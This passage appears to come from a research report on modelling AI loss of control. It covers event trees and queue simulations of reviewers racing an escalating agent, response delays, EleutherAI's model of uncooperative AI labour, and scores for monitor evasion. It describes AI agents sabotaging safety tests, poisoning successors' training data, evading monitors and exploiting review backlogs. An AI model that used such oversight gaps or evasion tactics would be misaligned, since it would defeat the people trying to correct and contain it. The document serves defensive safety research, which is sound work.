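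Carlucci and colleagues give examples from the published safety rules of AI developers. The documents describe the controls that enforce access rules, but not who writes the rules or checks how they change over time. Code reviewers judge each change separately, so they could approve many small changes that together weaken the company's security. The documents also name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment before an audit but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly.

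A dynamic tree can represent more than a simple chain. Siu notes that a simulation can include interactions of any complexity if analysts judge them important. Acosta and Siu's reactor model includes one that runs in both directions. If the crew fails to lower the pressure in the reactor, a relief valve on the damaged steam generator is more likely to open. If the crew fails to isolate that steam generator, lowering the pressure becomes harder. The two conventional studies that Acosta and Siu examined included only the first of these effects.

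A simulator can also represent a slow decline in oversight. Suppose the reviewers in the AI example find nothing for a year and become less careful, until each review is half as likely to contain an agent. The chance of loss after a foothold then rises from 17.3% to 48%, even though no device has broken and nobody has skipped a review. An analyst could also include feedback by letting the reviewers' success rate recover whenever they find a real intrusion.

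But the decline happens before the foothold, where the tree starts. To include the decline, the analyst would have to start the simulation a year earlier and follow about 120 reviews. An easier solution is to add a first branching for how alert the reviewers are when the agent gains its foothold. If reviewers were alert for half of all footholds and careless for the other half, the overall chance of loss would be 33%. The tree would still have to start from a foothold, so this doesn't help with a loss of control that has no identifiable beginning.

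The reply also depends on analysts knowing what to include. Acosta and Siu concede that their method cannot guarantee that it covers failures nobody has experienced or identified beforehand. Operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident by switching off a safety system they needed, a possibility that early risk studies seldom considered. Systems-theoretic methods could supply some of the missing branches. For example, an analyst could turn the late kill command that Carlucci and colleagues identified into a branching rule. The simulator would then calculate how late the command would be on each path.

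## A discrete-event simulation of detection and response

A dynamic event tree follows every branch, so each new uncertainty multiplies the number of branches. A *discrete-event simulation* instead follows one random history from start to finish, then repeats with new random numbers. This makes it practical to model a whole security team, including the other alerts that reviewers must handle while an AI agent is escalating.

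*Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) describes discrete-event simulation as a method that evaluates a system only when events occur. Hospitals use it to estimate patients' average wait and the probability that a patient waits longer than a given number of minutes. In a simulation of an AI company, alerts would take the place of patients.

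### A clock and a list of events

The program keeps a clock, the current state of the system and a list of future events with their times. It takes the earliest event off the list, moves the clock to that time and applies the rules for that event, which may add new events or cancel old ones. Nothing changes between events, so the clock can jump from one to the next.

```
start with an empty queue and an idle reviewer
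schedule the first ORDINARY ALERT
schedule a FOOTHOLD after a warm-up period

repeat until the run ends:
    take the earliest event off the list
    set the clock to its time

ORDINARY ALERT:  add it to the queue
                     schedule the next ORDINARY ALERT
    FOOTHOLD:        add the agent's alert to the queue
                     schedule ESCALATION
    REVIEW FINISHED: mark the reviewer as idle
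                     if the alert was the agent's,
                         schedule SHUTDOWN
    ESCALATION:      move the agent to its next stage
                     if that stage is "lost", end the run
                     otherwise schedule another ESCALATION
    SHUTDOWN:        cancel the pending ESCALATION
                     end the run as "contained"

    if the reviewer is idle and the queue is not empty:
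        start the oldest alert
        schedule REVIEW FINISHED
```

Each delay is random except the warm-up, which lets a normal queue build up before the agent appears. In one invented run, the agent gains its foothold at 9:00 with two alerts ahead of its own, and the program draws 10:10 as its escalation time. The reviewer finishes the three alerts at 9:04, 9:15 and 9:19. The third is the agent's, so the program schedules a shutdown half an hour later, at 9:49, which cancels the escalation. If the shutdown had taken an hour, the agent would have escalated first. Over many runs, the share that ends in "lost" estimates the probability of loss.

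### One reviewer, checked by hand

A simulation with a bug can still produce plausible numbers, so it is worth testing on a case with a known answer. In an invented example, one reviewer clears an average of 10 alerts an hour when busy. An agent's alert joins the queue, and the agent escalates after an average of two hours unless the reviewer gets to its alert first. Shutdown is immediate, and the run counts as a failure at the first escalation.

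Let $a$ be the number of alerts that arrive per hour, $c$ the number the reviewer can clear per hour, and $h$ the hazard of escalation, here 0.5 per hour. In the standard single-server queue, a new alert finds $n$ others ahead of it with probability $(1-\rho)\rho^n$, where $\rho = a/c$ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. The reviewer therefore has to finish $n+1$ reviews to deal with the agent. Each review is a race against escalation, which the reviewer wins with probability $c/(c+h)$, or 95%. With constant hazards every race starts afresh, so the chance of winning all of them is

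$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}(1-\rho)\rho^n\left(\frac{c}{c+h}\right)^{n+1} = \frac{c-a}{c-a+h}, \qquad P(\text{escalation first}) = \frac{h}{h+c-a}.$$

This is the same formula as for the race between escalation and recovery, with the reviewer's spare capacity, $c-a$, as the recovery rate. That capacity can be very small even if the reviewer works fast.

| Alerts per hour | Reviewer busy | Average number of open alerts | Average time to clear an alert | Chance of escalation first |
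|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes | 20% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours | 50% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours | 83% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of alerts rises by less than a quarter, but the time to clear them rises twentyfold. *Little's law*, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to human review of AI output, provides a quick check. The average time in the queue equals the backlog divided by the throughput, so a backlog of 19 alerts and a throughput of 9.5 an hour give an average of two hours.

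Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a review begins:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1+v}{2}\times\frac{1}{c}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average. If review times are exponentially distributed, $v$ is 1, and the average wait at 9.5 alerts an hour is 1.9 hours, plus six minutes for the review itself. If every review took exactly six minutes, $v$ would be zero, the wait would halve, and the chance of escalation would be 35% instead of 50%.

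The hand calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently at a constant rate, that review times are exponentially distributed, and that a single reviewer always handles the oldest alert first and never takes a break or makes a mistake. It also assumes that the agent's speed is independent of the queue's length and that the queue has been running long enough to reach its long-run pattern. Reaching that pattern takes on the order of nine hours at 8 alerts an hour but more than five months at 9.9, so a company that emptied its queue every Monday would never come close to the 83%.

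### Night shifts, priorities and other complications

*An Introduction to Classic DEVS* (2017), a tutorial, presents simulation as a more flexible alternative to mathematical solutions for queues. Several of the complications below have their own formulas under simple enough assumptions, but combining them requires a simulation. All the numbers in these examples are invented, and the rest of the hand calculation stays the same unless stated otherwise.

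**Night shifts.** With 5 alerts an hour and a reviewer on duty around the clock, the chance of escalation is 9%. If nobody works for eight hours at night, about 40 alerts are waiting in the morning, and the reviewer needs another eight hours to catch up because new ones keep arriving. An agent whose alert arrives just as the morning shift begins has an 86% chance of escalating before the reviewer reaches it. Averaging the number of staff over the whole day would hide this risk.

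*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, shows how to build such a model. It includes analysts' shifts, a first-come, first-served queue and alerts that expire if nobody reviews them in time. It assumes that the median review takes six minutes, and that an analyst stops 85% of frauds that involve a stolen account but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorises the payment. In a model of AI agents, an alert would expire when the agent escalated.

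**Priorities.** Suppose one of the 9.5 alerts an hour is urgent and the reviewer interrupts other work to deal with it. An agent with an urgent alert has a 5% chance of escalating first, compared with 50% without priorities. If its alert is wrongly ranked as routine, the chance is 52%. Priorities therefore barely increase the risk from routine alerts here, but they help only if the dangerous agent's alert is ranked as urgent. The formulas assume an alert keeps its rank, whereas a real team might promote an alert that has waited too long or that matches a new one.

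If one alert concerns four agents that escalate independently, the first of them will escalate after half an hour on average. At 8 alerts an hour, the chance that this happens before the review ends is 50%, compared with 20% for a single agent. When agents share what they find, as they did in July, one agent's success should also raise the hazard for the others. The simulation can model this by rescheduling their escalations.

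Agents that do more work may also trigger more alerts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. At 9.5 alerts an hour, pausing enough agents to cut alerts to 8 an hour would lower the chance of escalation from 50% to 20%. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would lower it to 6%.

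**Automatic cut-offs.** A rule could suspend any agent whose alert is still open after 30 minutes, while leaving the alert in the queue.

| Alerts per hour | Escalation first, no cut-off | Escalation first, 30-minute cut-off | Harmless agents suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 14% | 37% |
| 9.5 | 50% | 20% | 78% |
| 9.9 | 83% | 22% | 95% |

The cut-off limits the chance of escalation to 22% however long the queue becomes, because that is the chance that an agent escalates within half an hour. But if the queue were overloaded, the cut-off would suspend nearly every agent that triggers an alert, and managers might then disable the cut-off. The procedure OpenAI adopted after July allows up to an hour for the most serious alerts, which would limit the chance of escalation to 39% in this example.

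*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents while they run, holds certain actions until a human operator has ruled on them. Each rule that holds an action specifies how long the action would remain reversible, and the system refuses the action if the wait for an operator is longer than that. A long queue therefore delays the company's work without giving the agent an opportunity to take the action. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) also recommends pausing consequential actions before they take effect. Neither approach helps if the rules do not classify an action as consequential.

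**Shutdown approval.** So far, the shutdown has been immediate. Suppose instead that after the reviewer raises the alarm, both the security team and the team running the model must approve the shutdown, and each takes an hour on average. At 8 alerts an hour, the chance that the agent escalates before the shutdown is 57% if the teams work in parallel and 64% if one starts after the other finishes. If approval from either team were enough, the chance would be 36%.

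These figures assume that the teams have nothing else to do. In a real incident, the reviewer who raised the alarm might join a call with both teams and leave the alert queue unattended. The simulation can include this with one extra rule that keeps the reviewer busy until the shutdown. It can also show whether a second agent escalates during the call.

### Reviewers who tire, hurry or disagree

Some published models of human oversight focus on its cost. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a team of experts who share a queue of tasks handed over by an AI system, where the cost of each task rises with congestion. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team whose agents pass more problems to people as faults accumulate in the code. It updates the queue once per *sprint*, a fixed period of work, so it cannot show whether a reviewer reached an alert an hour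 too late.

Computer security has a longer history of such simulations. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists several that prioritize alerts for analysts. It notes that one assumes an unchanging threat and another uses a simplified model of an analyst. Both would be serious limitations in a model of an escalating agent.

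The simulation most relevant to the safety of AI agents models reviewer fatigue. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard scored each action and passed those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, its chance of judging a dangerous action correctly falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

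| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The guard lets dangerous actions through when it sends the reviewer too few actions, and the tired reviewer approves them when the guard sends too many. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The result also depends on having one reviewer who never recovers. In the last row, three reviewers taking turns would each handle about 42 actions and never tire, so sending them everything would let nothing through.

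Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers may check less even without getting tired. Time spent on one piece of AI output delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who weighs these delays against the risk of skipping a check will skip the less risky items when the queue is long. In one of their numerical examples, when the AI system produces risky drafts more often, the risk above which the reviewer checks a draft rises from 11% to 33%. They consider this troubling because scrutiny falls when more drafts need it.

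When a dangerous agent can escalate, however, hasty review can be safer than careful review. Suppose a careful reviewer clears 10 alerts an hour and recognises every dangerous agent, while a hasty reviewer clears 12 an hour and recognises 80% of them. If 8 alerts arrive an hour, the careful reviewer stops 80% of dangerous agents before they escalate and the hasty one stops 71%. If 9.9 arrive an hour, the careful reviewer stops only 17% and the hasty one stops 65%. A simulation that used a fixed success rate for reviews, or measured only waiting time, would not show this trade-off.

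Real reviewers also differ from one another. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that three security analysts reviewed the same unranked queue of 2,000 alerts and marked 17%, 24% and 62% of them for escalation to colleagues. This variation is a reason to draw a different reviewer for each simulated shift instead of using an average reviewer throughout, although the percentages do not show which analyst was right.

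### How many runs a rare outcome needs

If an outcome has probability $p$, the estimate from $n$ independent runs has a relative standard error of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}.$$

Estimating a loss probability of 20% with a relative standard error of 10% takes 400 runs, while estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 equally well takes about a million. The precision depends on the number of losses, and the million runs would contain about 100. If an analyst stopped after 10,000 runs in the second case, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no losses and might conclude that the system was safe.

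A million simulation runs would take about 17 minutes if each took a millisecond, but 114 years of agent time if each tested a real AI agent for an hour. To include real agents, analysts would have to measure the agents' behaviour in fewer tests and use the results as inputs to the simulation.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is *splitting*, which restarts the simulation from saved points, as a dynamic event tree does. Suppose that 1 in 100 footholds leads to spread and 1 in 100 of those leads to loss. The analyst first estimates the chance of spread from about 20,000 runs, saving the system's state each time spread occurs. Another 20,000 runs then start from these saved states to estimate the chance that spread leads to loss. Multiplying the two estimates gives the probability of 1 in 10,000 with roughly the same 10% error, from 40,000 runs instead of a million. The actual error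 will be somewhat larger because the second set of runs shares only about 200 starting states.

Sharing a queue causes a similar problem. At 9.9 alerts an hour, one long simulation might contain thousands of alerts that all waited behind the same backlog. Counting each alert as a separate run would make the result look far more precise than it is. The analyst should run many separate simulations, or space the alerts months apart in simulated time.

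### What response plans say about delays

A simulation needs a time, or a range of times, for every step of the response. Of three published proposals for handling serious AI incidents, only one gives a figure in hours, and only for a single step.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring AI companies in the United States to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the company's *national security case*, a document in which the company argues, before releasing a system, that the system does not endanger national security. Similar deadlines already apply to nuclear operators, who have between one and 24 hours depending on severity, and to laboratories, which have 24 hours to report an escaped organism.

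The 24-hour period for giving notice starts when a company discovers an incident, and Ortega leaves open how companies should discover incidents. The agency would coordinate containment where appropriate, but would have no deadline for doing so. In Ortega's hypothetical case, a company gives notice after six hours. If nobody intervened, an agent with the foothold rates of the four-state example would have a 5% chance of spreading within six hours and an 18% chance within 24. The agent in the alert-queue example would have a 95% chance of escalating within six hours and would almost certainly do so within 24.

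Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, cite an even faster real failure, in which a faulty algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They equate the chance that a failure causes harm with the chance that it takes effect before anyone stops it, which depends on how quickly people detect it and how quickly the stop switch works. When a failure happens this fast, notifying the government can help other companies and limit later damage, but the company has to contain the first failure itself.

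A 24-hour rule would make more difference where companies now take weeks to give notice. If one had covered the Australian government portal and required notice to the affected government, it would have cut the reported delay from 84 days to about 55. It would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to detect the access. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it is unclear whether it would have applied to the internal tests behind the July intrusion.

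*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies gaps earlier in the process. Governments and companies do not agree on the best warning signs, and there is no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. A simulation needs such a threshold to determine when a finished review leads to a shutdown order. Without one, an analyst has to make up both the threshold and the delay. The report's summary recommends preparing "rapid and flexible" containment measures but does not specify how rapid they should be.

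The report also warns that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A shutdown should therefore become less likely to succeed as the agent escalates, but in the pseudocode it always works, even after the agent has spread.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial incidents. For accidents, such as those caused by AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, he recommends *circuit breakers*. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Against an AI system that is resisting control, he recommends increasingly severe measures, each requiring authorisation from a higher level than the last. People would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat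 was gone.

Gruetzemacher describes the order of these steps but not how long each may take, and he leaves detection and verification largely outside the proposal's scope. In an example with invented times, agents escalate after two hours on average. A circuit breaker that acts within a minute would be too late for 0.8% of them, while a measure that needs three authorisations in a row, at an average of an hour each, would be too late for 70%. Someone also has to decide which kind of incident it is, which adds another delay and chance of error. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap and that automatic measures may suit some extreme adversarial cases. But he considers automatic measures generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could be catastrophic.

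He also argues that lifting containment before removing the threat returns the situation to where it started. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet less than two days after the company had rebuilt its compromised server. To allow for this, a shutdown in the pseudocode would not end the run but would schedule the removal of whatever the agent left behind and the return to normal service. If service returned before the removal, the program would schedule a new foothold.

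## EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

People could lose control of AI without the distinct events that a discrete-event simulation needs, such as a foothold or an alert. This could happen if AI systems did more and more of the work of building their successors and a growing part of that work weakened oversight. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of this process. It tracks the share of AI labour that works against oversight over time, without dividing the process into stages. EleutherAI offers the model as a proof of concept for an early warning system and describes it as less rigorous than typical academic work.

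### A clock that runs on growth

The model covers only the AI labour that goes into building more AI. This labour is *uncooperative* if a later, more mature audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce the same behaviour in later systems. An agent meets both conditions if it sabotages a safety test and alters training data so that its successor will do the same. The model measures labour by task, so an AI system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

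The model measures AI labour, $A$, in the same unit as human labour, $H_0$, which stays fixed. When the two are equal, which EleutherAI calls parity, removing the AI would roughly halve the speed of AI development. The model starts with AI labour at a fifth of human labour, based on an estimate that AI now speeds up human developers by about 20%.

The model measures time by growth in automation, $\sigma = \ln(A/A_0)$, where $A$ is the current amount of AI labour and $A_0$ is the starting amount. $\sigma$ increases by one each time AI labour grows by a factor of 2.72. If AI labour doubles every five months, as the central estimate assumes, this takes about seven months.

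This clock removes the need to predict how fast AI will advance. Suppose uncooperative labour grows by $\Lambda A F_u$ per day and all AI labour by $\Lambda A F$, where $\Lambda$ is the overall speed of growth, and $F_u$ and $F$ depend only on the current mix of labour and the state of monitoring. The uncooperative share $q_u$ then changes by $\Lambda(F_u - q_uF)$ per day, and the clock advances by $\Lambda F$ per day. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the change in share per unit of clock time, $F_u/F - q_u$, which does not depend on $\Lambda$. The share therefore goes through the same sequence of values whether growth is fast or slow, but at a different speed.

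### The equation for the uncooperative share

The full model multiplies this expression by a factor $\gamma$, because new systems also replace old ones:

$$\frac{dq_u}{d\sigma} = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F}-q_u\right),$$

$$F_u=(1-O_{\mathrm{fix}})\,G,\qquad G=k_{cu}q_c+k_{hu}q_h+k_{uu}q_u,\qquad F=q_c+q_h+k_{uu}q_u-\delta\,O_{\mathrm{fix}}\,G.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value at the start |
|---|---|---|
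| $q_u$, $q_c$ | Uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour | 5% and 95% |
| $q_h$ | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5, falling as AI labour grows |
| $G$ | New uncooperative labour before repair | 0.42 |
| $F_u$ | New uncooperative labour after repair | 0.30 |
| $F$ | All new AI labour | 5.9 |
| $k_{cu}$, $k_{hu}$ | Leakage from cooperative AI and from people | 0.062 each |
| $k_{uu}$ | Self-propagation of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative labour | 1 |
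| $O_{\mathrm{fix}}$ | Share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed | 28% |
| $\delta$ | Part of the intercepted labour that is lost | 0.7 |
| $\gamma$ | Turnover of AI systems relative to growth | 1.75 |

*Leakage* is uncooperative labour that people or cooperative AI systems produce by accident, for example by rewarding a model for hiding its errors. It runs in one direction only, since mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative. *Self-propagation* is new uncooperative labour that existing uncooperative labour produces, either through deliberate interference or because new systems inherit behaviour from old ones. Repair intercepts the same fraction of both. An output filter destroys the work it blocks, while retraining turns uncooperative labour into cooperative labour, and $\delta$ sets the balance between destruction and conversion.

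At the start, leakage is 0.062 × (0.95 + 5), or 0.37, and self-propagation adds 0.05. Repair removes 28% of the sum, leaving 0.30. Dividing by total production of 5.9 gives 5.1%, so the share barely changes at first. EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to produce this balance.

### Monitoring, evasion and repair

Three stocks determine how much misbehaviour developers can fix. Problems that they have documented but not fixed form the stock $b$, fixed problems form $s$, and $e$ contains everything that keeps misbehaviour out of sight. Developers observe a fraction $O_{\mathrm{obs}}=(b+s)/(b+s+e)$ of misbehaviour and have fixed a fraction $O_{\mathrm{fix}}=s/(b+s+e)$. The stocks change as follows:

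$$\frac{db}{d\sigma}=\frac{F_m}{F}-\rho b-b,\qquad \frac{ds}{d\sigma}=\rho b-s,\qquad \frac{de}{d\sigma}=\frac{F_e}{F}-e,$$

$$F_m=c_m\left(q_c+\frac{q_h}{a_{\mathrm{AI/H}}}\right),\qquad F_e=c_0F+a_{\mathrm{E/M}}\,c_m\,q_u.$$

Cooperative AI systems and people produce monitoring, $F_m$, at a rate set by $c_m$. The ratio $a_{\mathrm{AI/H}}$ compares AI with people at this work and equals 1 in the central case. Developers fix documented problems at the rate $\rho$, which is 1.27 per unit of model time. The model measures stocks per unit of AI labour, so growth in that labour dilutes them. The last term of each equation accounts for this by subtracting the stock itself.

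Evasion, $F_e$, has a passive and an active part. The passive part, $c_0F$, arises because larger and more autonomous systems are harder to check, even if they hide nothing. For example, an automated research organisation is harder to evaluate than an assistant with a few well-defined tasks. The active part comes from uncooperative labour, which in the central case produces evasion twice as effectively as cooperative labour produces monitoring ($a_{\mathrm{E/M}}=2$).

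### The central run and its faster relatives

With central values throughout, AI labour reaches parity with human labour after 2.3 doublings, or about a year. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily set its high-risk line at an uncooperative share of 10%. The share crosses that line when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity if AI labour keeps doubling every five months. It passes 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, and levels off near 25%.

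The plateau can be checked by hand. Human labour is negligible there, so $q_h$ is zero. At an uncooperative share of 25%, the stocks settle where developers observe 34% of misbehaviour and have fixed 19%. Leakage is 0.062 × 0.75, or 0.047, and self-propagation is 0.25. Repair reduces their sum to 0.24 out of a total production of 0.96, so the share stays at 25%.

Leakage accounts for 88% of new uncooperative labour at the start but 16% at the plateau. The uncooperative share of labour rises because AI labour replaces human labour, which leaves leakage per unit of development work unchanged but gives uncooperative systems more opportunity to reproduce themselves. EleutherAI therefore predicts that observed misbehaviour will rise at an increasing rate if policy stays the same.

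EleutherAI drew seven of the inputs at random to explore uncertainty. About 35% of the sampled runs stayed below 10% in the long term, and 12% of the high-risk runs settled between 10% and 20%. The other high-risk runs were usually faster than the central run.

| Runs that ended above 20% | AI labour relative to human labour when the share first crossed 20% | Approximate time after parity |
|---|---|---|
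| Fastest tenth | About 1 | None |
| Fastest quarter | 2 or less | Up to 5 months |
| Median | 10 | 1.4 years |
| Slowest quarter | More than 200 | More than 3 years |

### What would keep the share below 10%

Changing only the human inputs, such as leakage from human work, doesn't help in the long run, because human labour shrinks in importance. Any one of the following changes to the central run would be enough:

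| Input | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | Cut by about half |
| Self-propagation | Below 0.7 instead of 1 |
| Monitoring | About three times as productive, or three times the effort |
| Speed of repair | About six times as fast |

Faster repair has diminishing returns. Even extremely fast repair would leave the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have observed. EleutherAI concludes that safety is underfunded and suggests roughly tripling the investment, with many caveats.

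Tripling monitoring works mainly because it helps against passive opacity. In this model, growing complexity does more than deception to hide misbehaviour. Even if uncooperative systems made no effort to evade monitoring ($a_{\mathrm{E/M}}=0$), the equations would still give a plateau of about 18%.

If uncooperative labour reproduced itself just 4% more effectively than cooperative labour, the uncooperative share would rise towards 100% instead of levelling off, though this would take many decades at the assumed pace of growth.

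### No moment of handover

In the four-state example, people lose control at the moment the process enters the lost state. EleutherAI's equations contain no such moment, and parity has no special significance in them because leakage, self-propagation and monitoring operate both before and after it. EleutherAI therefore argues that developers should build systems that keep correcting themselves throughout, rather than aim only to reach some handover point in good condition.

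The smoothness comes partly from holding the inputs constant. To represent *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a new AI system is suddenly hostile to its developers, EleutherAI abruptly raised leakage to 0.9. Uncooperative labour then rose from about 25% to almost all AI labour, while AI labour grew from ten to a hundred times human labour. At that level of leakage, keeping uncooperative labour to just over 10% of AI labour would take 30 times as much monitoring and repair.

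When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary gradually by 20%, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 25–29%, depending on how often extreme values occurred. A temporary rise in uncooperative labour can do lasting damage, while a temporary fall adds little safety.

The 10% line is not a threshold for loss of control as defined earlier. People might still be able to stop every AI system when 15% of AI labour is uncooperative, or might be unable to stop a single well-placed one at 5%. EleutherAI states that the model is informative only while cooperative labour is dominant. Beyond that point, uncooperative systems might attack cooperative ones, which the equations leave out, so the model can describe growing danger but not loss of control itself.

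### Why observed misbehaviour is only a partial guide

Developers can't see the true uncooperative share, only $O_{\mathrm{obs}}\times q_u$, which is 2.5% at the start. When the true share rises, this observed rate usually doesn't fall at first, even though uncooperative labour also produces evasion. New evasion adds to an already large stock of passive opacity, and uncooperative systems have to operate for a while before they can build it. A sudden rise in misbehaviour would therefore raise the observed rate until evasion caught up and lowered it again.

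In the sampled runs, EleutherAI tested a simple alarm that sounds if observed misbehaviour is above today's level.

| When people check | Runs that stay below 10% if the alarm is silent | Runs that stay below 10% if the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| At parity | 60% | 29% |
| When AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

Given the overall 35%, these figures imply that an alarm at parity would go off in about two thirds of the runs that end well and miss about one in eight of those that end badly. Waiting until AI labour is five times human labour would reduce false alarms to about half of the runs that end well, but by then more than a quarter of the runs that end above 20% would already have passed 20%.

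A low observed rate of uncooperative labour can't rule out a bad outcome. For every good run in the sample, there was a bad run whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. With the central inputs, once the stocks have adjusted, an observed rate of 2.5% is consistent with a true uncooperative share of either 5% or about 92%. The 92% figure is far outside the range in which EleutherAI trusts the model, but it shows how the observed rate can fall when uncooperative labour dominates. A high rate is more conclusive, since an observed 20% means the true share is at least 20%.

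EleutherAI proposes running new audits on old models to estimate how much earlier audits missed. Suppose successive audits of one model find misbehaviour in 2.5%, 4%, 4.8% and 5% of tasks. The levelling off suggests a true rate of about 5%, so the first audit caught about half of the misbehaviour. Misbehaviour scores in Anthropic's published reports tend to rise when a newer audit tests the same model, as EleutherAI's equations predict. But the AI judges changed along with the audits, and a stricter judge that raised more false alarms would also give higher scores. The equations do not account for false alarms.

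### Early signs of instability in damaged drones

A different kind of warning sign comes from physical systems, many of which recover more slowly from small disturbances near a tipping point. This is called *critical slowing down*. If a system corrects half of each deviation before the next measurement, successive measurements have a correlation of 0.5, which rises to 0.9 if the system corrects only a tenth. An observer can track this *lag-1 autocorrelation* without knowing how the system works.

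van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, tested the idea on four-propeller drones with damaged blades. Here "loss of control" means that the aircraft becomes unstable and flies away. Their autonomous drone did this consistently at about 30% blade damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. They flew it 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% damage, hovering or following a course, with and without wind, and calculated the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds.

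At 10% damage the drone still flew almost normally, but its autocorrelation was higher than an undamaged drone's in 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage it was higher in 76% of comparisons. A second drone with a more tolerant controller could hover with 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose as the damage increased.

A warning sign that is right 59% of the time in such a comparison is weak evidence about any single flight. Van Beers and colleagues also point out that the signal doesn't show what is causing the problem or how far away the tipping point is. It needs a healthy baseline, so it could miss a system that was close to instability from the start. The observer must also measure the right quantity often and accurately enough.

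These conditions are hard to meet for AI labour. A single flight yields a long record of rotor speeds, whereas developers measure misbehaviour mostly when they release a new model. In EleutherAI's central case, a small disturbance to the plateau would take roughly three years to halve, so the AI systems would have changed before anyone could tell whether recovery was slowing.

### A behavioural score tested in contained scenarios

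In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for warning signs in the behaviour of AI models. They use 29 tasks to score each model for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and ability to evade monitoring. They multiply the three scores because they expect loss of control only when all three factors are present.

They then tested 13 models in 20 simulated scenarios, each with 20 variations, or 400 cases in total. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the specified dangerous action and an AI monitor missed it. Across models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. Across model-scenario pairs, using a score specific to each scenario, the correlation was 0.57. The scores thus account for about 70% of the variation between models but only about a third of the variation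 between pairs.

With 13 models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.95. This assumes the models are independent, but five of them belong to the Qwen family. Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own score, so the scenarios are not a fully independent test of that score. Many scenarios push the agent towards the dangerous action, so they may measure how readily it goes along with a harmful setup more than what it would do in ordinary use.

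The scores, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, rank models and are not probabilities. The test doesn't show how soon a failure would occur or whether people could recover from it. Huang and colleagues accept that simply multiplying the factors leaves out interactions between them, and that contained simulations can't confirm predictions about real loss of control.

The score did help choose a remedy for one model. Training the model against the three motives on which it scored highest cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Training against all five motives cut the rate by the same amount but did more harm to the model's general abilities. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion to expect lowered the rate further, to 22%. Such tests could provide better evidence about evasion for EleutherAI's model, but they don't measure whether misbehaviour passes from one generation of AI to the next.

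### How well the inputs are grounded

The starting share of 5% is an observed rate of 2.5% divided by an assumed observability of 50%. EleutherAI based the 2.5% on deception rates of 1.6% to 4.8% in OpenAI's monitoring and sabotage rates of 2–3% in Google DeepMind's simulations. The sabotage rates fell to fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios. EleutherAI based the 50% partly on test environments in which monitors caught between 30% and 90% of hidden side tasks. Allowing for the full ranges, it puts the true share between 1% and 67%.

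Leakage depends on these figures too, because EleutherAI calculated it by assuming that leakage and repair are now in balance. The self-propagation value of 1 has even less support. It is a default, defended partly by the argument that cooperative systems could copy any strategy that helps uncooperative ones spread. That argument is weak if the strategy depends on deception, as poisoning another system's training data does.

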